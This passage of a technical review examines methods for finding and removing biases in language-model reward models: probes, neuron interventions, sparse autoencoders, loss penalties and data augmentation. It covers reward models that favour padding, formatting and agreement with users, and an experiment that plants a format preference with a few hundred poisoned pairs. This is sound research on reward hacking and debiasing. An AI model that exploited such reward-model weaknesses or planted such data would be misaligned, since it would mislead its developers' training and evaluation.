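In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from single comparisons. They train a small language model, the explainer, to read a prompt and two answers and describe features that could explain why one answer scored higher.

In the first stage of training, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them. These explanations are plausible guesses, since GPT-4o can't know why the reward model prefers an answer. In the second stage, the explainer proposes several features for each of 4,000 pairs, and a rewriter tests every feature by adding it to the lower-scored answer and removing it from the higher-scored one. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer then learns by DPO to prefer the features that passed to those that failed.

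Editing in both directions guards against the tidying that distorts single rewrites. Let τ be the feature's true effect, and t the points that a rewritten answer gains from tidying:

change after adding = τ + t

change after removing = −τ + t

Suppose a feature adds τ to the score and the tidying done during an edit adds t. Adding the feature then changes the score by t + τ, and removing it changes the score by t − τ. The first change is positive and the second negative only if τ is larger than the absolute value of t. If τ is 0.1 and t is 0.3, Wang and colleagues' one-way edit would show a gain of 0.4, but the feature would fail the two-way test because removing it would also raise the score, by 0.2. This assumes that tidying adds the same amount to both answers, which won't always hold.

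The two-way test doesn't help when adding the feature also improves the content. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored answer is muddled, saying that cattle have wings but can't fly. To test whether the reward model scores direct answers higher, the rewriter added a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the new version is more clearly correct as well as more direct.

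He and colleagues evaluated the method on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For FsfairX, 48% of the features from their best explainer passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o when asked directly and 32% for the same explainer before the second stage. The improvement from 32% to 48% came from the reward model's feedback. The method of Jiang and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of attributes, reached 21%. More than half of the best explainer's features were therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed, even though the test counts any change in the right direction, however small.

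To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a feature only if it passed both edits and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining features into six. For a question about an updated model's performance, the table shows how each feature would change the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

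| Feature | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Says the same thing again in a second sentence |
| Prestigious style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" |
| Repeating the user's context | Opens by restating the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broader scope | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive wording | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

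These biases are more familiar than triple spaces, but the evidence for them is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured each of their biases over a whole set of prompts, whereas He and colleagues confirmed theirs in individual pairs, which shows that a feature can raise the score but not that it usually does. Assertive wording and precise uncertainty are also nearly opposite, so RM-Mistral-7B may favour each only in certain contexts.

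The comparison with human preferences is also weaker than the use of a judge on edited pairs. The reward model may pick the wrong answer in a pair because it missed a factual error, and a feature such as formal wording can then pass the test without having caused the mistake. Most of the data He and colleagues used to train the explainer came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels. If the 50 pairs came from there too, many of the preferences treated as human came from GPT-4.

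He and colleagues offer indirect support by using the features to retrain the reward model. They had GPT-4o add one of the six to rejected answers, checked that the preferred answers were still better, and fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on 775 such pairs and 775 ordinary ones. The model's score on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not come from the six features. The features added more on JudgeBiasBench, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data alone. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of the model that Wang and colleagues searched, the same procedure raised the score on each benchmark by about one point, hardly more than ordinary data did.

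In every targeted pair, the feature appears only in the rejected answer. A reward model can therefore lower its loss on these pairs by penalising the feature everywhere, even where a confidence level or a restated detail is useful. This would be the same kind of overcorrection as with length. One could check for it by making edited pairs from good answers and scoring them before and after the retraining.

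## Evidence from inside the reward model

The tests so far use only the score a reward model returns for a given text. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also read and change the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to the score. Reading them may show where a preference comes from, and changing them may remove the preference without retraining.

### Building a linear probe and projecting it out

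At the last token of an answer, the final layer of a typical reward model holds a list of a few thousand numbers, h. The last step, as Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Probing Preference Representations*, is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · h

Here w is a list of weights the model learns in training. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Fein and colleagues build a linear probe by collecting h for many answers with a feature and many without it, averaging each group, and subtracting one average from the other:

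p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / ‖mean h with the feature − mean h without it‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list when drawn as an arrow, so the division gives p a length of 1. For answer length, the two groups were the padded and unpadded versions of the same correct maths solutions. The product p · h then measures how far an answer's activations point in the "padded" direction, and projection subtracts that part:

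h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

The number α sets how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Putting h_corrected into the weighted sum gives the corrected score:

r_corrected = r − α(p · h)(p · w)

Suppose h had only two entries. If h averages (4, 5) over the padded solutions and (1, 1) over the unpadded ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the weights be w = (2, 1). The table shows the correction with α = 1 applied to two answers to one prompt.

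| | Long, wrong answer | Short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations h | (5, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Score w · h | 15 | 10 |
| Amount along the probe, p · h | 7 | 3 |
| Activations after projection | (0.8, −0.6) | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Corrected score | 1 | 4 |

Each unit along the probe added p · w = 2 points to the score, and the long answer had four more units than the short one. Without those 8 points, the short answer scores higher. To remove several features at once, Fein and colleagues first make the probes perpendicular to one another, so that any overlap between them is subtracted only once.

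When the reward model's last step is a weighted sum, slightly changing its final weights from w to w − (p · w)p makes the same correction without altering h.

### Reading a feature is weaker evidence than removing it

If the weights in the example are changed to w = (4, −3) and everything else stays the same, the probe still separates long answers from short ones just as well, because it depends only on the activations. But p · w is now 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the length information in the activations doesn't affect the reward model's scores, and projection leaves every score unchanged.

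Reward models probably often encode features that don't affect their scores. They start out as language models, which have to track layout and subject to predict the next word. A successful probe therefore shows only that the model encodes this information. If removing a direction changes the scores, the scores depended on that direction.

MRMBench, a benchmark by Wang, Huo and colleagues, measures only whether h contains information about six qualities, including verbosity. They freeze a reward model and train a small classifier on h to predict labels for these qualities. With FsfairX, the classifier distinguished verbose answers from succinct ones 79.5% of the time. This doesn't show whether FsfairX rewards verbosity, penalises it or ignores it.

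The accuracies should also be compared with a baseline. Of the 16 reward models in the published results, five scored exactly 90.9% on complexity and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity, as one would expect if their classifiers gave nearly every answer the most common label. If so, the classifier for FsfairX did worse on verbosity than one that always guessed that label.

The same paper proposes a way to find out which qualities a particular score relies on, called inference-time probing. The researchers group answers by label, take the centre c of each group's activations, and measure how far a new answer lies from it:

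d = ‖h − c‖

They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres, for example, as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. But the formula doesn't contain w, so it would give the same distances for a reward model that ignored harmlessness.

The distances may still help identify scores to distrust, because an answer far from every centre is unlike the labelled data. When Wang, Huo and colleagues dropped such answers during PPO, the policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the model it started from. It won 57.4% with ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random. These figures come from a single training seed.

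### What projection did to length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tried projection on five reward models: the DeBERTa model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and three from the Skywork-V2 family. In the table, the length gap is how many points more often a reward model picks the correct maths solution when that solution is padded. The hedging penalty is how many points of accuracy the model loses when the correct answer opens with the "I'm not entirely sure" phrase. An unbiased model would score zero on both. The last column gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after the combined corrections.

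| Reward model | Length gap | Hedging penalty | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34.2 → 0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.4 → 25.6 |
| AllenAI 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 89.4 → 88.9 |

After the correction, the hedging penalty almost disappears in all five models. The length gap shrinks a lot in four of them, regardless of its direction. In Skywork-V2-8B it barely changes, and the improvement on padded solutions isn't statistically significant. The DeBERTa model chose the padded correct solution 83.7% of the time before the correction and 46.6% after it, which is close to chance.

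The hedging probe came from the same phrase that the test used, which makes the test easier to pass. To see whether the probe generalises, Fein and colleagues found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the correction changed which answer won. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The probe seems to respond to hedging in general, though the difference is modest.

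Position bias concerns the order in which the prompt lists possible answers. In one test, a question ended with four comma-separated options, and the reward model scored each option as a reply. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the other four models were generally more accurate when it came first. On maths questions, projection reduced the gap between first and last place from 37.2 points to 8.7 for the DeBERTa model, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork-V2-8B.

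Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after, depending on which feature Fein and colleagues removed. They conclude that the corrections do no significant harm, but they count any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which they say is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Their conclusion holds for these averages because the measured losses are much smaller than 5 points. The largest loss in the table is 1.9 points, for the AllenAI model.

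Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. In Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers fell from 10.68 points to 5.52 with the corrections combined, although accuracy stayed the same. Smaller gaps alone wouldn't change which answer best-of-N picks, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. In PPO, the policy would gain less reward by moving away from its starting model, so a developer would have to lower the KL penalty to get the same amount of training.

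Projection can remove useful information along with the bias. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence more often when they could identify the right answer. For Skywork-V2-8B, the correlation was 0.35 without projection, 0.35 with partial removal (α = 0.5) and 0.13 with full removal. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, full removal raised it from 0.18 to 0.39. The same projection strength can help one reward model and harm another, so it needs to be checked on each model.

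### The length probe in best-of-N

Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the relevant measure of length bias is the correlation between score and length within each prompt. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. They built a new length probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts, then tested it on 512 other prompts. The mean absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

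An earlier correction by Huang and colleagues estimates the effect of length from answers to many prompts pooled together. On pooled answers, it cut the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the average was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction, because four of the five reward models now favoured short answers. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would have thought the bias was gone.

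The projection's effect on the quality of the chosen answers is less clear. On AlpacaEval, with an LLM judge and an adjustment for length, answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it slightly more than half the time for four reward models and 46% of the time for the AllenAI model. On held-out maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved by 3.6 points. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

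The AlpacaEval probe is also less clean than the maths one. The longest of 64 ordinary answers is probably more complete than the shortest, so the direction may capture completeness as well as length. Projection can only show that scores depend on a direction. Knowing what the direction represents requires knowing what differed between the answers used to find it.

### Fixing individual neurons

A more fine-grained approach changes single neurons, the individual units in each layer, before their output reaches the final list h. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) do this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, with a method called CIRM. They cover five style features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of an answer's words that also occur in the prompt.

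They ran a reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and correlated every neuron's activation at the last token with the amount of each feature. For each feature they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model scores a new answer, they hold those neurons at their median values. Write m for the selected neurons and m* for the medians, and the comparison between two answers changes from

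r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

to

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two answers, each with its prompt. The selected neurons are now the same for both, so they can't contribute to the gap. Shinoda and colleagues fixed 1.7% of the neurons in a GRM reward model with 2 billion parameters and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

The paper's opening example is a question about why leaves change colour. One answer is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. FsfairX scored the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. After the intervention, the false answer scored −3.125 and the correct one −3.063, so the correct answer ranked higher. But the original scores were almost tied, equivalent to a 50.4% chance of preferring the false answer, and a very small change in the right direction was enough to reverse the ranking.

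The wider results are similarly small. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer is shorter, CIRM raised accuracy from 89.3% to 89.4% for GRM and from 77.9% to 78.0% for FsfairX. Subtracting points for length raised FsfairX to 85.1% on those pairs, but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the longer answer is better. CIRM avoids that drop but changes little. It made both models worse on pairs where the better answer has fewer paragraph breaks.

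Shinoda and colleagues also had the models choose the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts, and counted how often the best answer had more of each feature than the worst. After correction, GRM's figure fell from 67.6% to 61.9% for exclamation marks and from 54.9% to 51.7% for length. FsfairX's figures for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold all rose slightly. Policies trained by DPO on FsfairX's corrected choices still did a little better on AlpacaEval, so a reduction in these biases can't explain that improvement.

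The neurons most correlated with the features are mainly in the early layers. For length, most are in the components that determine which earlier tokens the last token draws on. Shinoda and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models pick up style through shallow processing. These correlations show where information about style can be read, not where it affects the score. An ordinary language model may well show the same pattern in its early layers. To find out which layers affect the score, one could fix the neurons of one layer at a time and compare the change in scores with the change from fixing the same number of random neurons.

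### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and CIRM both need someone to name the feature first. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, can find features in a reward model's activations without that step. A researcher can then look for features that change the score. In an early attempt in 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, removed features one at a time, and recorded how the score changed.

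One feature was active on the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses, or raised it for thanks and for admitting a mistake. Adding an exchange of thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. Removing the relevant features usually eliminated only part of the difference in score, even when the researchers removed several at once, so each preference probably depended on more than the features they had found.

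*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), builds the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, takes a Llama model, discards the upper half of its layers, and puts the autoencoder at the midpoint. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the remaining layers and one weight per feature, but leaves the autoencoder fixed. The score is

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

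where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. In the larger version, at most 192 of about 65,000 features can be active for an answer, so a tester can list everything that contributed to its score. This removes the problem with reading alone, because the weight states what each feature is worth.

It is still hard to tell what a feature means. GPT-4o wrote each feature's label after reading texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of its three published examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature often activates on that line, SARM may be rewarding a polite closing phrase, much as Skywork-V2-8B rewarded "Hope this helps!" after answers about Python. Another feature, with a negative weight and the label "derogatory and offensive", activates on a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

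Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant to show that the weights can be used to control scores. Scores for good answers to safety prompts went up, and scores for other answers hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the formula, because multiplying wᵢ by c changes a score by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. But the experiment also shows that the feature is active mostly on the intended answers. The same edit on a feature for bold text or a political subject would directly test for a format or topic bias, but the published experiment covers only safety.

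Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy report that their first attempts to find undesirable features with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful. One possible reason is that most features that raise the score are desirable, so someone still has to sort through them to find the others. A preference for something like triple spaces may also be spread over many features, none of which looks suspicious alone.

### Agreement with the user

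Fein and colleagues distinguish biases that a single direction can largely correct, such as length, hedging and position, from "high-complexity" biases that resist this correction. Their main example of a high-complexity bias is sycophancy, which they test by having the user suggest an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model got right without a suggestion, the model preferred the suggested answer between 24% (Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

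They built a probe from replies that agree with the user's suggestion and replies that disagree, then projected it out. Wrong agreement fell significantly in 12 of 20 combinations of reward model and question set, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for the AllenAI model on maths. Helpful agreement fell in 18 of the 20, sometimes drastically. In that same AllenAI combination, it fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. They conclude that agreement is entangled with signals the reward model needs.

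But this outcome is hard to avoid, because the measure of helpful agreement covers questions that the reward model got wrong by itself and the user then answered correctly. A reward model that ignored users' opinions would gain nothing from those answers, so it would score badly on helpful agreement and perfectly on wrong agreement. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B came close to this on one set of mixed reasoning tasks, where wrong agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0% and helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. There the projection worked as intended. The harder cases are those where wrong agreement stayed high, as it did for the DeBERTa model.

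### Preferences for particular models' styles

The other bias in the resistant group is a preference for writing that resembles a particular language model's. To measure it, Fein and colleagues use the probability that a language model m assigns to an answer:

s_m = (1 / number of bytes) × Σ log P_m(token)

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other language models

The first line measures how predictable the answer is to m. Clear, ordinary prose is predictable to every language model, so the second line subtracts the other models' median score. If one Qwen model gives an answer −0.50 and the median of the others is −0.60, Δs is 0.10, so the answer is more typical of that Qwen model than of the others.

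They computed this for ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 4,800 answers and correlated it with each reward model's scores. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for all five reward models. A typical correlation of 0.1, when squared, accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. The largest single correlation, between Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was 0.37, which accounts for about 14%.

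All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the two built on Llama and the one built on DeBERTa. Four of the five had their own base model among the ten, and the correlation with it was always weaker, between −0.05 and 0.19. So the reward models don't seem to favour answers typical of their own base models. Perhaps answers that are unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are better.

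The calculation also pools answers to 2,400 prompts, even though scores aren't comparable across prompts. If a reward model happens to give high scores on coding prompts, and one language model is unusually good at predicting code, the scores will correlate with Δs even if the reward model has no preference for style. Each prompt came with two answers, so correlating the difference in Δs between them with the difference in their scores would avoid this problem. Until someone does that, Fein and colleagues' description of these rewards as "contaminated" seems too strong.

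### A complex bias or a poor probe?

When projection fails, the bias may be encoded in a way that no single direction captures, or the researcher may have picked the wrong direction. Fein and colleagues try to tell which by training a linear classifier to separate two groups of answers by their activations, removing the direction it used, and training another. If the first classifier succeeds and the second does no better than chance, one direction held nearly all the linearly readable information. The table gives the range of the classifiers' scores across the five reward models, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

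| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Wrong or right agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Hedging fits the simple category well, but for the other biases the division is less clear than Fein and colleagues suggest. They class style as complex and position as simple, yet in two of the reward models the first classifier separated style better than position. Removing one direction also brought classification accuracy for style close to chance in four of the five models. They don't report trying to project style out, so their claim that a linear correction can't work for style is untested.

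The method is also a poor guide to whether projection will work. For length in Skywork-V2-8B, the first classifier reached 0.999 and the second only 0.587, the pattern expected when a single direction holds most of the length information. Yet projecting out the length probe hardly changed how the model scored padded solutions, so the penalty on padding must have come largely from something else in the activations.

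For sycophancy, the probe separated agreeing from disagreeing, while the classifiers had to separate agreeing with a wrong suggestion from agreeing with a right one. The classifiers' task is possible only if the activations contain some sign of which answer is correct. A result near chance may therefore mean that the reward model no longer represents the correct answer once a user asserts another, which would be a lack of knowledge more than a complicated encoding of a bias. The first classifier did best on the two reward models whose scores were least swayed by wrong suggestions, although five models are too few to prove a link.

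A nonlinear classifier trained on the same activations could help decide between these explanations. If it separates correct agreement from incorrect agreement where a linear classifier can't, the information is present but encoded nonlinearly, and a more complex intervention might use it. If it also fails despite enough training examples, the reward model probably doesn't represent the difference at that layer. Removing a direction there could still make the model less deferential, but it couldn't help the model distinguish when the user is right.

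## Training experiments that plant or remove a bias

Editing a reward model's activations can show that its scores depend on a feature, but not where that dependence came from. To find out, researchers change the training data or the loss, retrain the model and repeat the test.

### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs of answers in UltraFeedback whose ratings differed by more than 1.0, which left 71,600 pairs, and then deleted those that contained the formats they wanted to study. They added a small number of planted pairs to this baseline. Each planted pair contained an answer with bold text or a list and the same answer without that format, and the label always favoured the formatted version. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 edited pairs per format. The table shows how often it chose the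 formatted version.

| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Chose bold (%) | Chose the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5 |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, or four training batches of 128. So few pairs are enough because the two answers in a planted pair differ only in format, so the reward model can lower its loss only by scoring the format higher. In an ordinary pair, it could also use accuracy, tone or length. The baseline also contained no formatted answers to counter the planted pairs. Many rejected answers in ordinary data contain lists, so 500 planted pairs might have less effect there.

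But ordinary data can produce an equally strong preference. When Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without deleting anything, the reward model chose bold in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. In a slightly different selection of UltraFeedback pairs, they found that bold text was only 0.53 percentage points more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. That gap is close to the planted 0.70%, and the resulting preference for bold is almost the same.

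These percentages are skews, so they don't show how many points the format adds to the score. The planted preferences were still large enough to affect policies trained on these reward models, which used more of the planted formats.

The result for lists has another weakness, because Zhang and colleagues made the planted pairs and the test pairs in the same way. If removing a list leaves awkward sentences or line breaks behind, the reward model may have learned to penalise those as well as to favour lists. Removing bold formatting leaves the words unchanged, so the result for bold is more reliable.

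### What remains after deletion

The reward model trained without planted pairs still chose bold in 115 of 200 pairs (57.5%). Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias and conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the preference. But a model with no preference would choose bold in 86 to 114 pairs about 95% of the time, so the result is only just outside that range, with a p-value of about 0.04. Zhang and colleagues also tested lists, and an unbiased model would fall outside the 95% range on at least one of the two tests about 10% of the time.

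In a later experiment, a reward model also trained without the pairs with formatted answers chose bold in 49% of pairs. The two runs average 53%, which is weak evidence that any preference for bold remained.

If a small preference did remain, it could have come from the base model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit preferences from their base models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses bold in about 43% of its answers to AlpacaEval prompts. Zhang and colleagues also worked with a version of Llama 3 that uses bold in only 0.37% of its answers. Training a reward model from that version on the same data would help test this explanation.

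Either way, deletion removed most of the preference, which is good evidence that the training data caused it. But it required discarding 57% of the pairs. The table compares deletion with training on all pairs and with a two-headed reward model, explained below. The last four columns give accuracy on the categories of RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues first removed benchmark pairs in which only one answer had the format, so that a format bias could not affect accuracy.

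| Training | Chose bold (%) | Chose the list (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads, all pairs | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Deletion lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset, but the deleted pairs may also have been unusually informative, since people often use lists for instructions and worked solutions. Deleting 57% of the pairs at random would distinguish between the two explanations.

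### Two heads and a correlation penalty

The two-headed reward model keeps all the data and changes the loss. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from ODIN, a 2024 method for reducing length bias. The network gives each answer two scores, rᴬ for quality and rᴰ for format, and their sum has to predict the labels:

ranking loss = −log σ([rᴬ + rᴰ](preferred) − [rᴬ + rᴰ](rejected))

By itself this loss wouldn't determine which score takes up the preference for bold. A second term does that:

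format loss = |ρ(rᴬ, n)| − ρ(rᴰ, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch. The format loss is lowest, at −1, when rᴬ is uncorrelated with the amount of formatting and rᴰ rises linearly with it. The total loss is the ranking loss plus λ times the format loss, calculated once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones. After training, developers can use the quality score alone.

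Zhang and colleagues write, in both the preprint and the published version, that they used only rᴰ for scoring. This is almost certainly a slip for rᴬ, which the paper introduces as the score for quality. The loss trains rᴰ to follow the amount of formatting, so a model scored by rᴰ should choose bold nearly every time, yet the reported figure is 50.5%. Anyone reproducing the method should use rᴬ.

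Bold text is rare in UltraFeedback, and if no answer in a batch has any, the correlation is undefined. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the format loss for batches without it. With λ = 0.1 and a penalty on bold alone, the grouping raised accuracy on the Chat category from 84.2% to 98.0%.

A reward model can be biased on individual prompts even if the correlation across a batch is near zero. The answers in a batch belong to different prompts, whose scores aren't directly comparable, and higher scores for lists in how-to questions could cancel lower scores for lists elsewhere. The results on edited pairs partly address this problem, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. But the 53% figure is an average over 200 pairs, and a model with opposite biases on different kinds of prompts could produce it.

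### Penalising more than straight-line correlation

Suppose three answers have 100, 200 and 300 words and get scores of 0, 3 and 0. Length determines the score completely, but the correlation is zero, so a correlation penalty would leave this preference for medium length alone. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, address this with a method called DIR. It replaces correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. The objective is

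maximise I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; b)

where I is mutual information, "preference" is the reward model's predicted choice, and b is the unwanted attribute, such as which answer is longer. Maximising a lower bound on the first term amounts to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. For the second term, they train a small classifier q to predict b from H, the reward model's final activations for both answers. The penalty over a batch of B pairs is

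(1/B) Σᵢ [log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)]

which compares how well the classifier predicts each pair's own label with how well it would predict the label of a random pair. If each answer position is the longer one in half the pairs, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90%, the penalty is ½(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails.

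The printed formulas put a minus sign before this penalty and minimise the total, which would reward the model for keeping the information. The text makes clear that Li and colleagues intend to remove the information, so the sign is probably another slip.

DIR reportedly reduced length, sycophancy and format biases and outperformed earlier methods on general benchmarks. However, it may remove more information than it needs to, because it penalises information about a bias in the activations even when the reward model doesn't use it for scoring. The model also needs some information about length to check whether an answer meets a user's 50-word limit. If the classifier is weak, DIR may instead remove too little, because the penalty can fall to zero while the information remains in a form the classifier can't detect.

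The objective also conflicts with accuracy when the attribute is related to quality. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the longer answer was more complete in 60, the shorter one in 20, and neither in 20. A reward model whose choices carry no information about length has to choose the longer answer in 50 pairs. Even if it chooses the shorter answer in all 20 ties, it must still choose the less complete answer in at least 10 pairs. The size of λ determines how close training comes to that even split. A correlation penalty creates a similar conflict.

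### Teaching the model to reject a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs without changing the loss, an approach called counterfactual data augmentation. They searched the Skywork data for pairs where neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, and paired it with the original preferred answer, which was still labeled the winner. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned existing reward models on them.

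The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Fine-tuning on several features at once also helped with length, jargon and vagueness.

The average miscalibration rate hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration rate (percentage points) |
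|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Almost all of the improvement comes from vagueness and jargon, the features on which the reward models' preferences had differed most from people's. The results for the other three features each changed by only three to five of 100 test pairs, which could be noise.

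Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection, which the method would be expected to produce. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did and chose flattery less often than people did. As in He and colleagues' targeted pairs, the feature appears only in rejected answers, so nothing stops the correction once the model matches people. A developer could first measure how often people prefer each feature and augment only for those the model overvalues, or add pairs in which the better answer has the feature.

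In the new pairs, GPT-4o has rewritten every losing answer but none of the winning ones, so the reward model could also lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's wording. Testing on the edited pairs wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions. One remedy is to have GPT-4o also rewrite the winning answers without adding the feature.

### A repair that moved the bias

Repairing a reward model can also change its preference for features the repair doesn't target. In the format tests by Zhang and colleagues, OffsetBias, the fine-tuned version of FsfairX, favoured bold text less than FsfairX did but favoured lists more.

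The largest change was in affirmative openings such as "Sure". FsfairX chose the affirmative version in 59.5% of pairs and OffsetBias in only 30.5%, so a mild preference became a strong aversion. Across all six formats, the average distance from a neutral 50% fell from 24 points to 21 after the fine-tuning. The new data mostly changed which formats the model favoured and only slightly reduced its overall sensitivity to format.

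One possible reason is that the repair data has format patterns of its own. If its preferred answers contain more lists, the reward model learns from them just as it did from the planted pairs. The planting experiment shows that a few hundred pairs could be enough. Counting the formats in the added data would test this. A developer who retests only the targeted bias after a repair would miss such side effects.

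### Changing only the final weights

Retraining a reward model takes time and new data. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead change only w, the weights that turn the final activations h into a score. They cover seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

They first train a sparse autoencoder on the difference in h between preferred and rejected answers, using 53,678 pairs from the Skywork data. This autoencoder reserves a unit for each of the seven features, whereas with an ordinary one the researcher has to work out what each unit means. Training ties the length unit to differences in word count, for example, and for most features it also uses rewrites that add or remove the feature. An extra unit absorbs whatever all the rewrites have in common, which serves a similar purpose to Reber and colleagues'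 second rewrite.

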